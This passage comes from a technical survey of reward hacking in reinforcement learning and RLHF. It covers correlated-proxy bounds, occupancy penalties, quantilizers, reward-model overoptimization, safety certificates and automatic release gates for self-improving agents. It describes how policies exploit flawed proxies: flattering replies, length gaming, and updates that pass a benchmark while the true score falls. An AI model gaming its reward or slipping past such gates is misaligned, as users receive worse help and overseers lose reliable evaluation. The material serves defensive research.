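The term in braces is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The shares add up to 1. In the rest of this section, J is the average true reward R per step, which equals the sum of μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. Ĵ is the same average for the proxy reward R̂.

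Next, standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the baseline's behaviour:

Z = (R − J(π_b)) / σ and Ẑ = (R̂ − Ĵ(π_b)) / σ̂.

The proxy is *r-correlated* if the average of Ẑ · Z over the baseline's behaviour is a positive number r. Reward hacking again means that optimising the proxy leaves the true return below the baseline's, but the definition now covers only r-correlated proxies.

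This definition leaves out proxies that were never reasonable. Optimising the exact opposite of the true reward doesn't count as reward hacking, even though the result is bad. A mediocre new policy doesn't count either, as long as it does no worse than the baseline. In the example with two actions, the action with the better marks helps less, so r is −1 and the marks don't qualify as a proxy.

The definition also allows a proxy to be very wrong about behaviour that the baseline rarely or never shows. The worst-case gap bound from the opening section does not allow such errors, because it depends on the proxy's largest error anywhere.

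### The theorem and why it holds

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the candidate's distance from the baseline by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between their occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_b(s, a) − 1.

This is the mean squared importance weight, minus 1. For a single reply, it is 1 for the earlier candidate that asks questions 60% of the time instead of 20%. The theorem states that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

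provided that the candidate never does anything the baseline never does. Both gains are relative to the baseline.

The proof uses Ẑ − rZ, the part of the standardised proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Over the baseline's behaviour, this part has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a quantity's average can change between two distributions to the square root of the product of its variance and χ². So over the candidate's behaviour, Ẑ − rZ averages at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). This average equals the standardised proxy gain minus r times the standardised true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

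Suppose r = 0.8 and the candidate raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires moving further from the baseline, so that χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, and the candidate may be worse than the baseline.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy:

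true gain / σ ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the standardised proxy gain. In the two cases above, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5, and −0.24 instead of −0.25. Both bounds become positive at the same point, when g exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). The sharper one therefore clears exactly the same candidates, but promises more for those that pass.

No candidate can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. With χ² = 1, the limit is one standard deviation, and the correlation determines how close to it the candidate must come:

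| r | Proxy gain needed for any guarantee | Largest guaranteed true gain, original bound | Largest guaranteed true gain, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With a weak proxy, the candidate has to use nearly all of its distance from the baseline to raise the proxy. Success conditioning does this when there is only one kind of question and one reply. In that case, one perfect round of success conditioning raises real help whenever r is positive.

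### Rare replies and long conversations

The theorem handles rare errors much better than the worst-case bound does. Suppose one in a thousand of the baseline's replies is confident and wrong, rated five standard deviations above average but five below average in real help. These replies lower r by only about 0.025, but they become dangerous if a candidate makes them common. If a candidate gives them 5% of the time and otherwise behaves like the baseline, χ² rises to about 2.4. With r = 0.8, the guarantee would then require the proxy to rise by 0.93 standard deviations, but these replies raise it by only about 0.25. The theorem therefore gives this candidate no guarantee, which is correct because its true return has fallen.

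A positive bound is harder to get for long conversations. If the state is the whole conversation so far, and the candidate asks questions 60% of the time at each of ten replies, χ² is about 204, and the proxy would have to rise by 8.6 standard deviations before the bound became positive. The large weights that cause this also make estimates from logged data unreliable. Treating similar conversations as one state would reduce χ², but the theorem then requires the reward to depend only on those broader states.

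### Why the penalty has to cover situations

Companies that train language models on human preferences usually penalise differences between the model's action probabilities and the baseline's. These are easier to compute than differences in occupancy, but small changes to single actions can add up.

Suppose each reply from the baseline has a 1% chance of starting a flattering tone that lasts for the rest of the session, and the candidate raises that chance to 2%. After 100 replies, 63% of the baseline's sessions and 87% of the candidate's have turned to flattery. If the chances were 0.1% and 0.2% and sessions lasted 1,000 replies, these percentages would be almost the same, but the candidate's average difference from the baseline per reply would be about ten times smaller. A penalty on that average therefore becomes negligible in a long enough session, even though the harm remains.

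Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Whatever the penalty's formula and strength, they can build an environment in which some policy scores better than the baseline on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. They choose the environment after the penalty is fixed, so the proof doesn't rule out a penalty designed for one particular environment.

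The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its answer can't affect which prompt it receives. They differ once the chatbot holds a conversation or uses tools.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in language-model training, penalises large probability ratios less than χ² does, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio rather than the ratio itself. If a nonsensical phrase makes up one in 100,000 of the baseline's replies and 1% of the candidate's, a ratio of 1,000, it adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence and about 10 to χ².

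### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). A second neural network learns to distinguish the candidate's behaviour from the baseline's, and its output estimates the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The method lowers the reward for behaviour that is much more common under the candidate than under the baseline, updates the policy, and repeats.

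They tested it in five environments, each with a known flaw in the proxy:

- The traffic proxy was average speed, and the true reward depended on commute times.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- A controller for patients with type 1 diabetes had a proxy that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot watering tomatoes earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato looked watered.
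- For a language model, a small reward model (a network that scores answers) supplied the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Baseline | Proxy without penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
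|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments. Policies trained with the occupancy penalty beat the baseline wherever Laidlaw and colleagues tested that penalty separately. The action penalty made almost no difference in the pandemic simulation and did not improve results in glucose control. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline's action probabilities, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

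Training with the χ² penalty improved the language model modestly. Across the five runs, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the baseline's between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. With the KL penalty, the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one run ended in reward hacking. The larger reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation against it could also lead to reward hacking.

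These figures show what the penalties can achieve when somebody picks their strength by looking at the true reward, which a company can't do. For glucose control, the full results for the χ² penalty on states and actions were:

| Penalty strength | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (thousands) | −164.0 | −127.0 | −93.3 | −55.2 | −47.5 | −50.9 | −113.3 |

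Only three of the seven settings beat the baseline's −72.6. The most surprising result is in the last column, where the policy did much worse than the baseline despite having the strongest penalty. The theorem requires a strength of σ̂ · √(1 − r²), which is never more than σ̂, and σ̂ was 0.05 here, so that penalty should have been strong enough for any r. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the exact χ² and a policy that scores no worse than the baseline on the penalised proxy. Training only approximates both, so the proof of the formula doesn't extend to the policies the software produces.

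Liu and colleagues found one such approximation error. ORPO's policies still did things the baseline never did, because the network that estimates the ratio was undertrained. Training it longer reduced this behaviour considerably.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies directly against the worst true reward consistent with r. As expected, these policies did better than ORPO's in the worst case, and they had similar true rewards. When tested on 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, they also had higher average returns and less variation than ORPO's over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. But the worst-case scores leave out any trajectory containing behaviour the baseline never showed, because the reward for such behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

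### What the company would need to know

To use the theorem, the company needs r, the correlation between its proxy and a reward it can't observe. Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. These values were set by tuning, so they don't measure how good the proxies were.

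Since r depends only on the baseline's behaviour, the company can estimate it before any user interacts with the candidate. If experts scored 400 randomly chosen baseline replies on how much they really helped, and the correlation between those scores and the ratings was 0.8, the standard error would be roughly 0.02. The company would still be relying on the experts' judgement, and its estimates of the candidate's proxy gain and χ² would also have errors.

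Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.8 for a learned reward model if its mean squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. But this is the error in predicting how much users are actually helped, not how they rate the help.

The estimate also stops being valid when the candidate becomes the new baseline. Suppose an update halves the spread of the ratings because the assistant now gives mostly well-rated replies. Even if the relation between ratings and real help stays the same (a straight line with constant scatter), a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.55. The next candidate then needs 83% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the baseline, instead of 60%. A company that kept using 0.8 through a series of such updates would overstate its guarantee more and more.

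The other condition, that the candidate only does things the baseline sometimes does, rules out many useful updates. If the old assistant couldn't run code, the theorem gives no guarantee for a new one that can, however well the ratings track real help. If the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, the candidate must take it too. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases for every r between 0 and 1 where some policy improves both rewards without any new behaviour, but the bound never rises above zero.

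### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to limit harm without assuming any correlation between the proxy and the true objective. A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the baseline's probabilities. With q = 0.1, the assistant could draw many replies from the baseline, keep the tenth with the highest proxy scores and send one of them at random.

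No reply can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. So for any harm c that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ E_baseline[c] / q.

With q = 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold. This bound covers harms that nobody has measured or thought of, unlike the correlation theorem or a test for listed harms. Expected harm reaches this limit when all the harmful replies are among the best rated, as they might be if users like being misled.

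How much protection this gives depends on the baseline:

| Harmful replies from the baseline | Most the quantilizer could give, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 10% or more | 100% |

As with SPIBB, a fault that is already common in the baseline's replies can appear in every reply. The bound can also be inadequate for a rare harm if that harm is very serious. If the baseline gives life-threatening advice once in 10,000 replies, the quantilizer could give it once in 1,000. A larger q would be safer but would improve the proxy less.

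The harm bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, but the correlation theorem sometimes does. A quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1, which is 9 for q = 0.1. If ratings are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees that real help will rise only if the proxy gain exceeds 1.8, so q = 0.1 falls just short. With q = 0.2, the proxy gain is 1.40 and the threshold is 1.2, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations. Harm could then rise at most fivefold.

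The harm bound is also weaker for conversations. If the assistant picks each of ten replies separately from the top tenth, a particular conversation can become up to ten billion times as likely as before, which makes the bound useless for harms that build up over several replies. Ranking whole conversations instead would keep the factor at ten, but the company would need a reliable simulation of how users respond.

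## Reward models in language-model training

Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply it produces, and there are too many replies for people to rate. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a company therefore trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which replies people prefer. It then optimises the language model against those predictions, so the reward model's average score becomes the proxy.

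### From comparisons to a score

People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that each reply has a score r, and that people prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the first reply scores one point higher than the second, the predicted chance that people choose it is 73%, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them.

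The reward model also scores replies unlike any that people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be unreliable for the kinds of replies that optimisation will produce.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true objective. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

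They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n replies from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the baseline. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − βd)

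reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Larger reward models had a smaller β in both cases, so the gold score took longer to decline.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, where the slope α − 2βd is zero. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. Between these two points, the candidate is worse than at its peak but still better than the baseline. It counts as reward hacking only beyond the second point.

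The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the turning point comes at roughly n = e^(1 + α²/4β²). With hypothetical values of α = 1 for both reward models and β = 0.2 for the better one, the gains in gold score would be:

| Replies drawn (n) | Distance d | Better reward model, β = 0.2 | Weaker reward model, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.83 (peak) |
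| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | −0.26 |

Raising β by 50% lowers the turning point from about 1,400 replies to 43. A company that slightly misjudged its reward model could therefore miss the peak by a wide margin.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula describes averages, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten replies was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge reply's.

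Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies outside the range the reward model was trained on. For example, the model may learn from ordinary replies that longer is better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rose.

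In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting policy. It only made training converge earlier, much like stopping it by hand, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. They also warn that the experiment can't measure any gap between people's labels and what those people want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

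The pattern also appears in methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so this is better evidence for a rise and fall than for any particular formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

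Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps, but each additional round helps less. If a company splits the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold gain of βd · log k, so going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites later experiments by Wolf and colleagues (2025), in which repeated rounds also reduced overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

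Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true scores of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best a policy can do is find the best relevant reply among those 2M, so

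true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. With p = 0.001, the limit that the data set is 3.3σ for 100,000 comparisons and 3.9σ for a million.

Experiments tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and small reward models trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold gain grew in line with √log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and the labels came from the gold model, so the rule is untested on human preferences and on actual policy training.

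The theory suggests that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). In best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons would then justify drawing about ten times as many replies. But this only describes how the limit should grow, and a company would still need to know what limit to start with. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold score, which a company may not have.

### Can training stop in time without the true objective?

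The proxy score usually keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, so it gives little warning. Gao and colleagues also couldn't fit a satisfactory formula to the proxy score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for a signal in the language model's internal activations instead, which differed clearly between eight overoptimised replies and eight normal ones. This is promising, but the sample is tiny and the comparison required knowing beforehand which replies were overoptimised.

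Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that uses an assumption about the true objective in place of the objective itself. They treat each policy's occupancy measure (its discounted visits to each state and action) as a point in space. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction.

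Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy. If the true reward is less than 90° from the proxy, the true return rises too. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 40° from the proxy and the face deflects the path by 60° to the opposite side. The path is then 60° from the proxy and 100° from the true reward, so the proxy still rises while the true return falls.

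The company doesn't know where the true reward lies, but suppose it knows that the angle is at most θ. The true return can't fall as long as the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy. This gives a rule that uses only the proxy: stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · (largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance).

In the example, the proxy rises at cos 60° = 0.5 times its largest possible rate. Training therefore stops if θ = 40°, where the threshold is 0.64, but may continue if θ = 20°, where the threshold is 0.34. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly reverses the inequality. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of proxy gain only decreases along the path, the policy at this stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path.

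They tested the rule on thousands of small artificial environments in which they knew both rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule stops as soon as the return under *any* reward within the angle might start to fall, and on average this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The theorem behind the rule holds for any two policies, so it could also serve as a release gate. If the proxy gain divided by the distance between candidate and baseline is at least the threshold, the candidate is no worse than the baseline on any reward within angle θ of the proxy. This resembles the correlated-proxy bound from the previous section, except that the angle is measured over every possible state and action, not just those the baseline visits.

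Both uses depend on θ. If the company sets it too low, the result can be as bad as training with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements, which again means measuring the true objective, at least on a sample. They did not test the rule on language models, and the visit counts are also hard to compute for large systems.

### Why a low error is not enough

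A company might instead check how accurately the reward model predicts people's scores on new replies. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this check can mislead, because a reward model with a low average error on the data can still lead to a policy far worse than the best possible one. They call this *error-regret mismatch*.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the baseline policy's replies is useless, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1 instead of 0. If the reward model scores everything else correctly, its average error is 0.0001. Optimisation can then produce a policy that gives the useless reply every time. That policy's KL divergence from the baseline would be log 10,000 ≈ 9.2, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues covered with best-of-n.

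Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a bad policy. Similar problems remain when training penalises distance from the baseline. In the example, the average error would have to be well below 0.0001 to rule out the failure, and the company would need to know how rare the worst mistakes are to set that limit.

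### A certificate for a learned cost

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian framework to language models. They train two networks on separate human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harmfulness. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost, plus a generous allowance for uncertainty, below a limit τ. The algorithm returns the candidate only if it passes the usual Seldonian test, in which the cost model scores its answers to held-back prompts.

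The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm doesn't return a model whose expected cost exceeds τ. Like the insulin algorithm, this one relies on a t-test, and the guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The theorem also defines "No Solution Found" as safe, although a company that then keeps its baseline is only as safe as the baseline.

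The theorem uses the learned cost because no person scores the candidate's answers in the test. The certificate therefore doesn't cover any kind of harm that the cost model fails to detect.

The limit is also hard to interpret because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score would leave those differences unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, included training terms that pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so a cost of zero doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. The company could avoid this problem by testing the candidate's cost minus the baseline's on the same prompts, since the constant would cancel. The certificate would then mean that the candidate is no more harmful than the baseline, though still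 according to the cost model.

In their main experiment on the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the algorithm 30 times with δ = 0.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a method with a true failure rate of 10% would also have no failures in 30 runs about 4% of the time. Because no candidate was unsafe, the safety test never had to reject one.

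They also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with one run each. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. In an evaluation that didn't use the cost model, GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It judged the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases, more harmful in 29 and equal in 25. With so few prompts, this is only borderline evidence of a difference.

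### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward model hardly matter for training, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how probability moves between replies during training. In the simplest case they consider, the pressure on a reply is

(its current probability) × (its reward − the current average reward),

and training favours replies with high positive pressure. If a reply's reward is below the average, it will generally not gain probability, so it makes little difference exactly how low its score is.

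Mediocre replies can hold training back. Suppose the baseline gives a poor reply 60% of the time, a fair one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.244. The pressure on a reply is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is 0.139 for the fair reply and 0.008 for the excellent one. Training therefore concentrates on the fair reply and may take a very long time to shift to the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly scores the fair reply 0, the average drops to 0.01, the pressure on the fair reply becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent reply has positive pressure.

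In a release gate, the same mistake would let through a much worse policy. If the baseline always gives the fair reply and the candidate gives the excellent one 10% of the time and the poor one 90%, the proxy rises from 0 to 0.1 while the true return falls from 0.6 to 0.1. A company that trains with such a reward needs a different metric to decide whether to release the model.

Errors on rare replies also do little damage, but only if training is short. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely change the policy if the replies' initial probability is below a limit. This limit shrinks exponentially with training time. In one setting of their formula, doubling the time from one unit to two makes the limit about 22,000 times lower. This fits the finding of Fluri and colleagues, because a rare error that is harmless early in training can dominate later.

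The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues weighted a reward model's mistakes by how much harm they were expected to do in training. The resulting accuracy measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Discounting doubt and repairing the reward

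*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving a reward less weight when value estimates or human raters disagree about it. In small grid worlds, this cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The tests used simulated raters, and none involved a language model.

The method assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. If all the raters like a flattering reply and all the networks have learned this, the networks agree and the method applies no discount. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so adding more of them may not reveal a shared mistake. The paper itself studies audits, which check some replies against a gold reward during training. It reports that frequent audits reduce the proxy reward a policy earns that is not backed by any gold reward.

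Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour alongside examples from a reference policy, such as the baseline.
3. Ask people which example in each pair they prefer.
4. Adjust the correction to fit their answers, and start again.

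The method is designed to leave the reward alone where people agree with the original proxy. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the rejected example over raising the score of the preferred one, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that the proxy overrates. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so the correction can still adapt if the proxy has other kinds of faults.

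On simulated control tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons, also simulated, than learning a reward from scratch and did at least as well as every alternative tested. In a simplified setting, a variant of the method has a proven limit on its total shortfall over all rounds. Individual rounds can still produce policies worse than the baseline within that limit. The method learns from those policies, so a company would have to run them in a simulator or a closed test before exposing users to them.

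## Self-improving agents judged by a proxy

A system that rewrites itself can produce candidates faster than people can review them, so its release gate usually has to be automatic. An error budget limits how often such a gate wrongly accepts a candidate on a fixed metric. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can judge the true objective directly and always be right.

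### Why no gate accepts exactly the true improvements

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a computer program. In their simplest case, the true objective J is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. A *certifier* is a program that reads the code of the baseline and the candidate and always stops with a verdict (a "total computable" function). It is *sound* if it accepts only true improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They prove that no certifier is both sound and complete.

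For the proof, take a baseline that outputs 0, so J = 0, and suppose that a sound and complete certifier exists. Someone can then write a candidate that runs the certifier on the baseline and on the candidate's own code, and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the certifier accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the certifier rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the certifier has turned away a true improvement. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.)

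The same argument works for any true objective that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of programs' behaviour. They extend it to show that no search procedure can always return one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, although that task looks easier. Allowing the gate to be random and to err up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin tosses and work out the gate's usual verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but it still exists.

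These are worst-case results, and they don't show that any real system will encounter such a candidate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that always keeps the baseline is sound. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is sound and can still improve, but it misses infinitely many true improvements. The theorem doesn't apply to the statistical gates in earlier sections, because they only limit wrong acceptances, may miss improvements, and use a score that a finite test can measure. It also doesn't apply to gates that use human input.

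A time limit restores both guarantees in a weaker form. If the list of candidates is finite and each may run for at most T steps, the gate can run them all and find one with a higher time-limited score whenever the list contains one. The self-referential candidate now fails because running the gate inside itself takes more than T steps. But the guarantees cover only the time-limited score, which is a proxy.

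### Every update passes and the true score falls

Moser and colleagues then construct a series of updates that this proxy gets badly wrong. There are 2k tasks. The benchmark counts correct answers that arrive within the time limit, while the true score counts correct answers whenever they arrive. Version i answers the first i tasks correctly at once, gets the last i wrong, and answers the rest correctly but just too late. With k = 3 there are six tasks:

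| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Benchmark | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | late | late | late | late | late | late | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | fast | late | late | late | late | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | fast | fast | late | late | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

The first update speeds up task 1 and breaks task 6. The benchmark registers the gain but not the loss, because version 0 never answered task 6 in time. The second update speeds up task 2 and breaks task 5, and the third speeds up task 3 and breaks task 4. With 2k tasks and k updates, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k, and the gate accepts every update.

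The certifier proof relies on a self-referential candidate, one whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict. The drift example involves no self-reference, adversary or sampling error. Each acceptance is correct according to the benchmark, so a stricter error budget would not have prevented any of them.

In the terms of the opening section, the gap between the true objective and the proxy falls from 6 to 0, so the benchmark scores version 3 accurately. The harm came from underrating the baseline, which a company would miss if it checked the benchmark's accuracy only on the latest version.

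Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If the limit is long enough, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the decline is obvious. But the company has to guess how long is enough. It must also have kept version 0, since it can't tell from the latest version's score of 3 out of 6 that an earlier one could do all six. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can drift if the system learns when the longer tests will come.

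### Updates that change the world around them

A test can also differ from deployment because the world reacts to the new policy. The off-policy estimates described earlier assume that users respond to a given reply the same way under either policy. But other players in a card game, or other drivers in traffic, may adapt to the new policy.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, build this reaction into the definition of an improvement. Let M[π] be the world that results from deploying policy π. For an update from π to π′, they compare

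proxy improvement = Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)

deployment improvement = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

*Improvement fidelity* is how well the measured differences between candidate updates and the baseline match the true differences, in sign and in order, over the updates the system actually proposes. A canary test can miss part of the true difference because, when only 1% of users have the candidate, the world may still behave much as it did under the baseline.

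A proxy can be accurate about policies in general and still have no fidelity. Suppose 100 policies have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the proxy scores all correctly except two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Its average error is 0.0002. But if the system keeps proposing to replace the better of those two with the worse, each change is approved because it raises the proxy score, even though it lowers the true value.

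The main experiments used two simplified poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and a repeated stag hunt from the Melting Pot suite, in which players gain most by cooperating. For 30 starting situations in each game, Wang and colleagues scored a fixed panel of candidate updates twice, once with a proxy that takes little compute and again after the other players had responded. They also allowed making no update. In 51 of the 90 situations, none of the options that the proxy rated best was among the best after deployment.

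A second experiment with Leduc suggests that updates are especially dangerous when opponents react slowly. Among updates that scored as improvements on the proxy, 2.5% did harm after opponents had adapted for one step, and 51.7% did harm after eight. A trial that ended after the first step would have missed nearly all of the harmful updates.

### Spending scarce deployment tests

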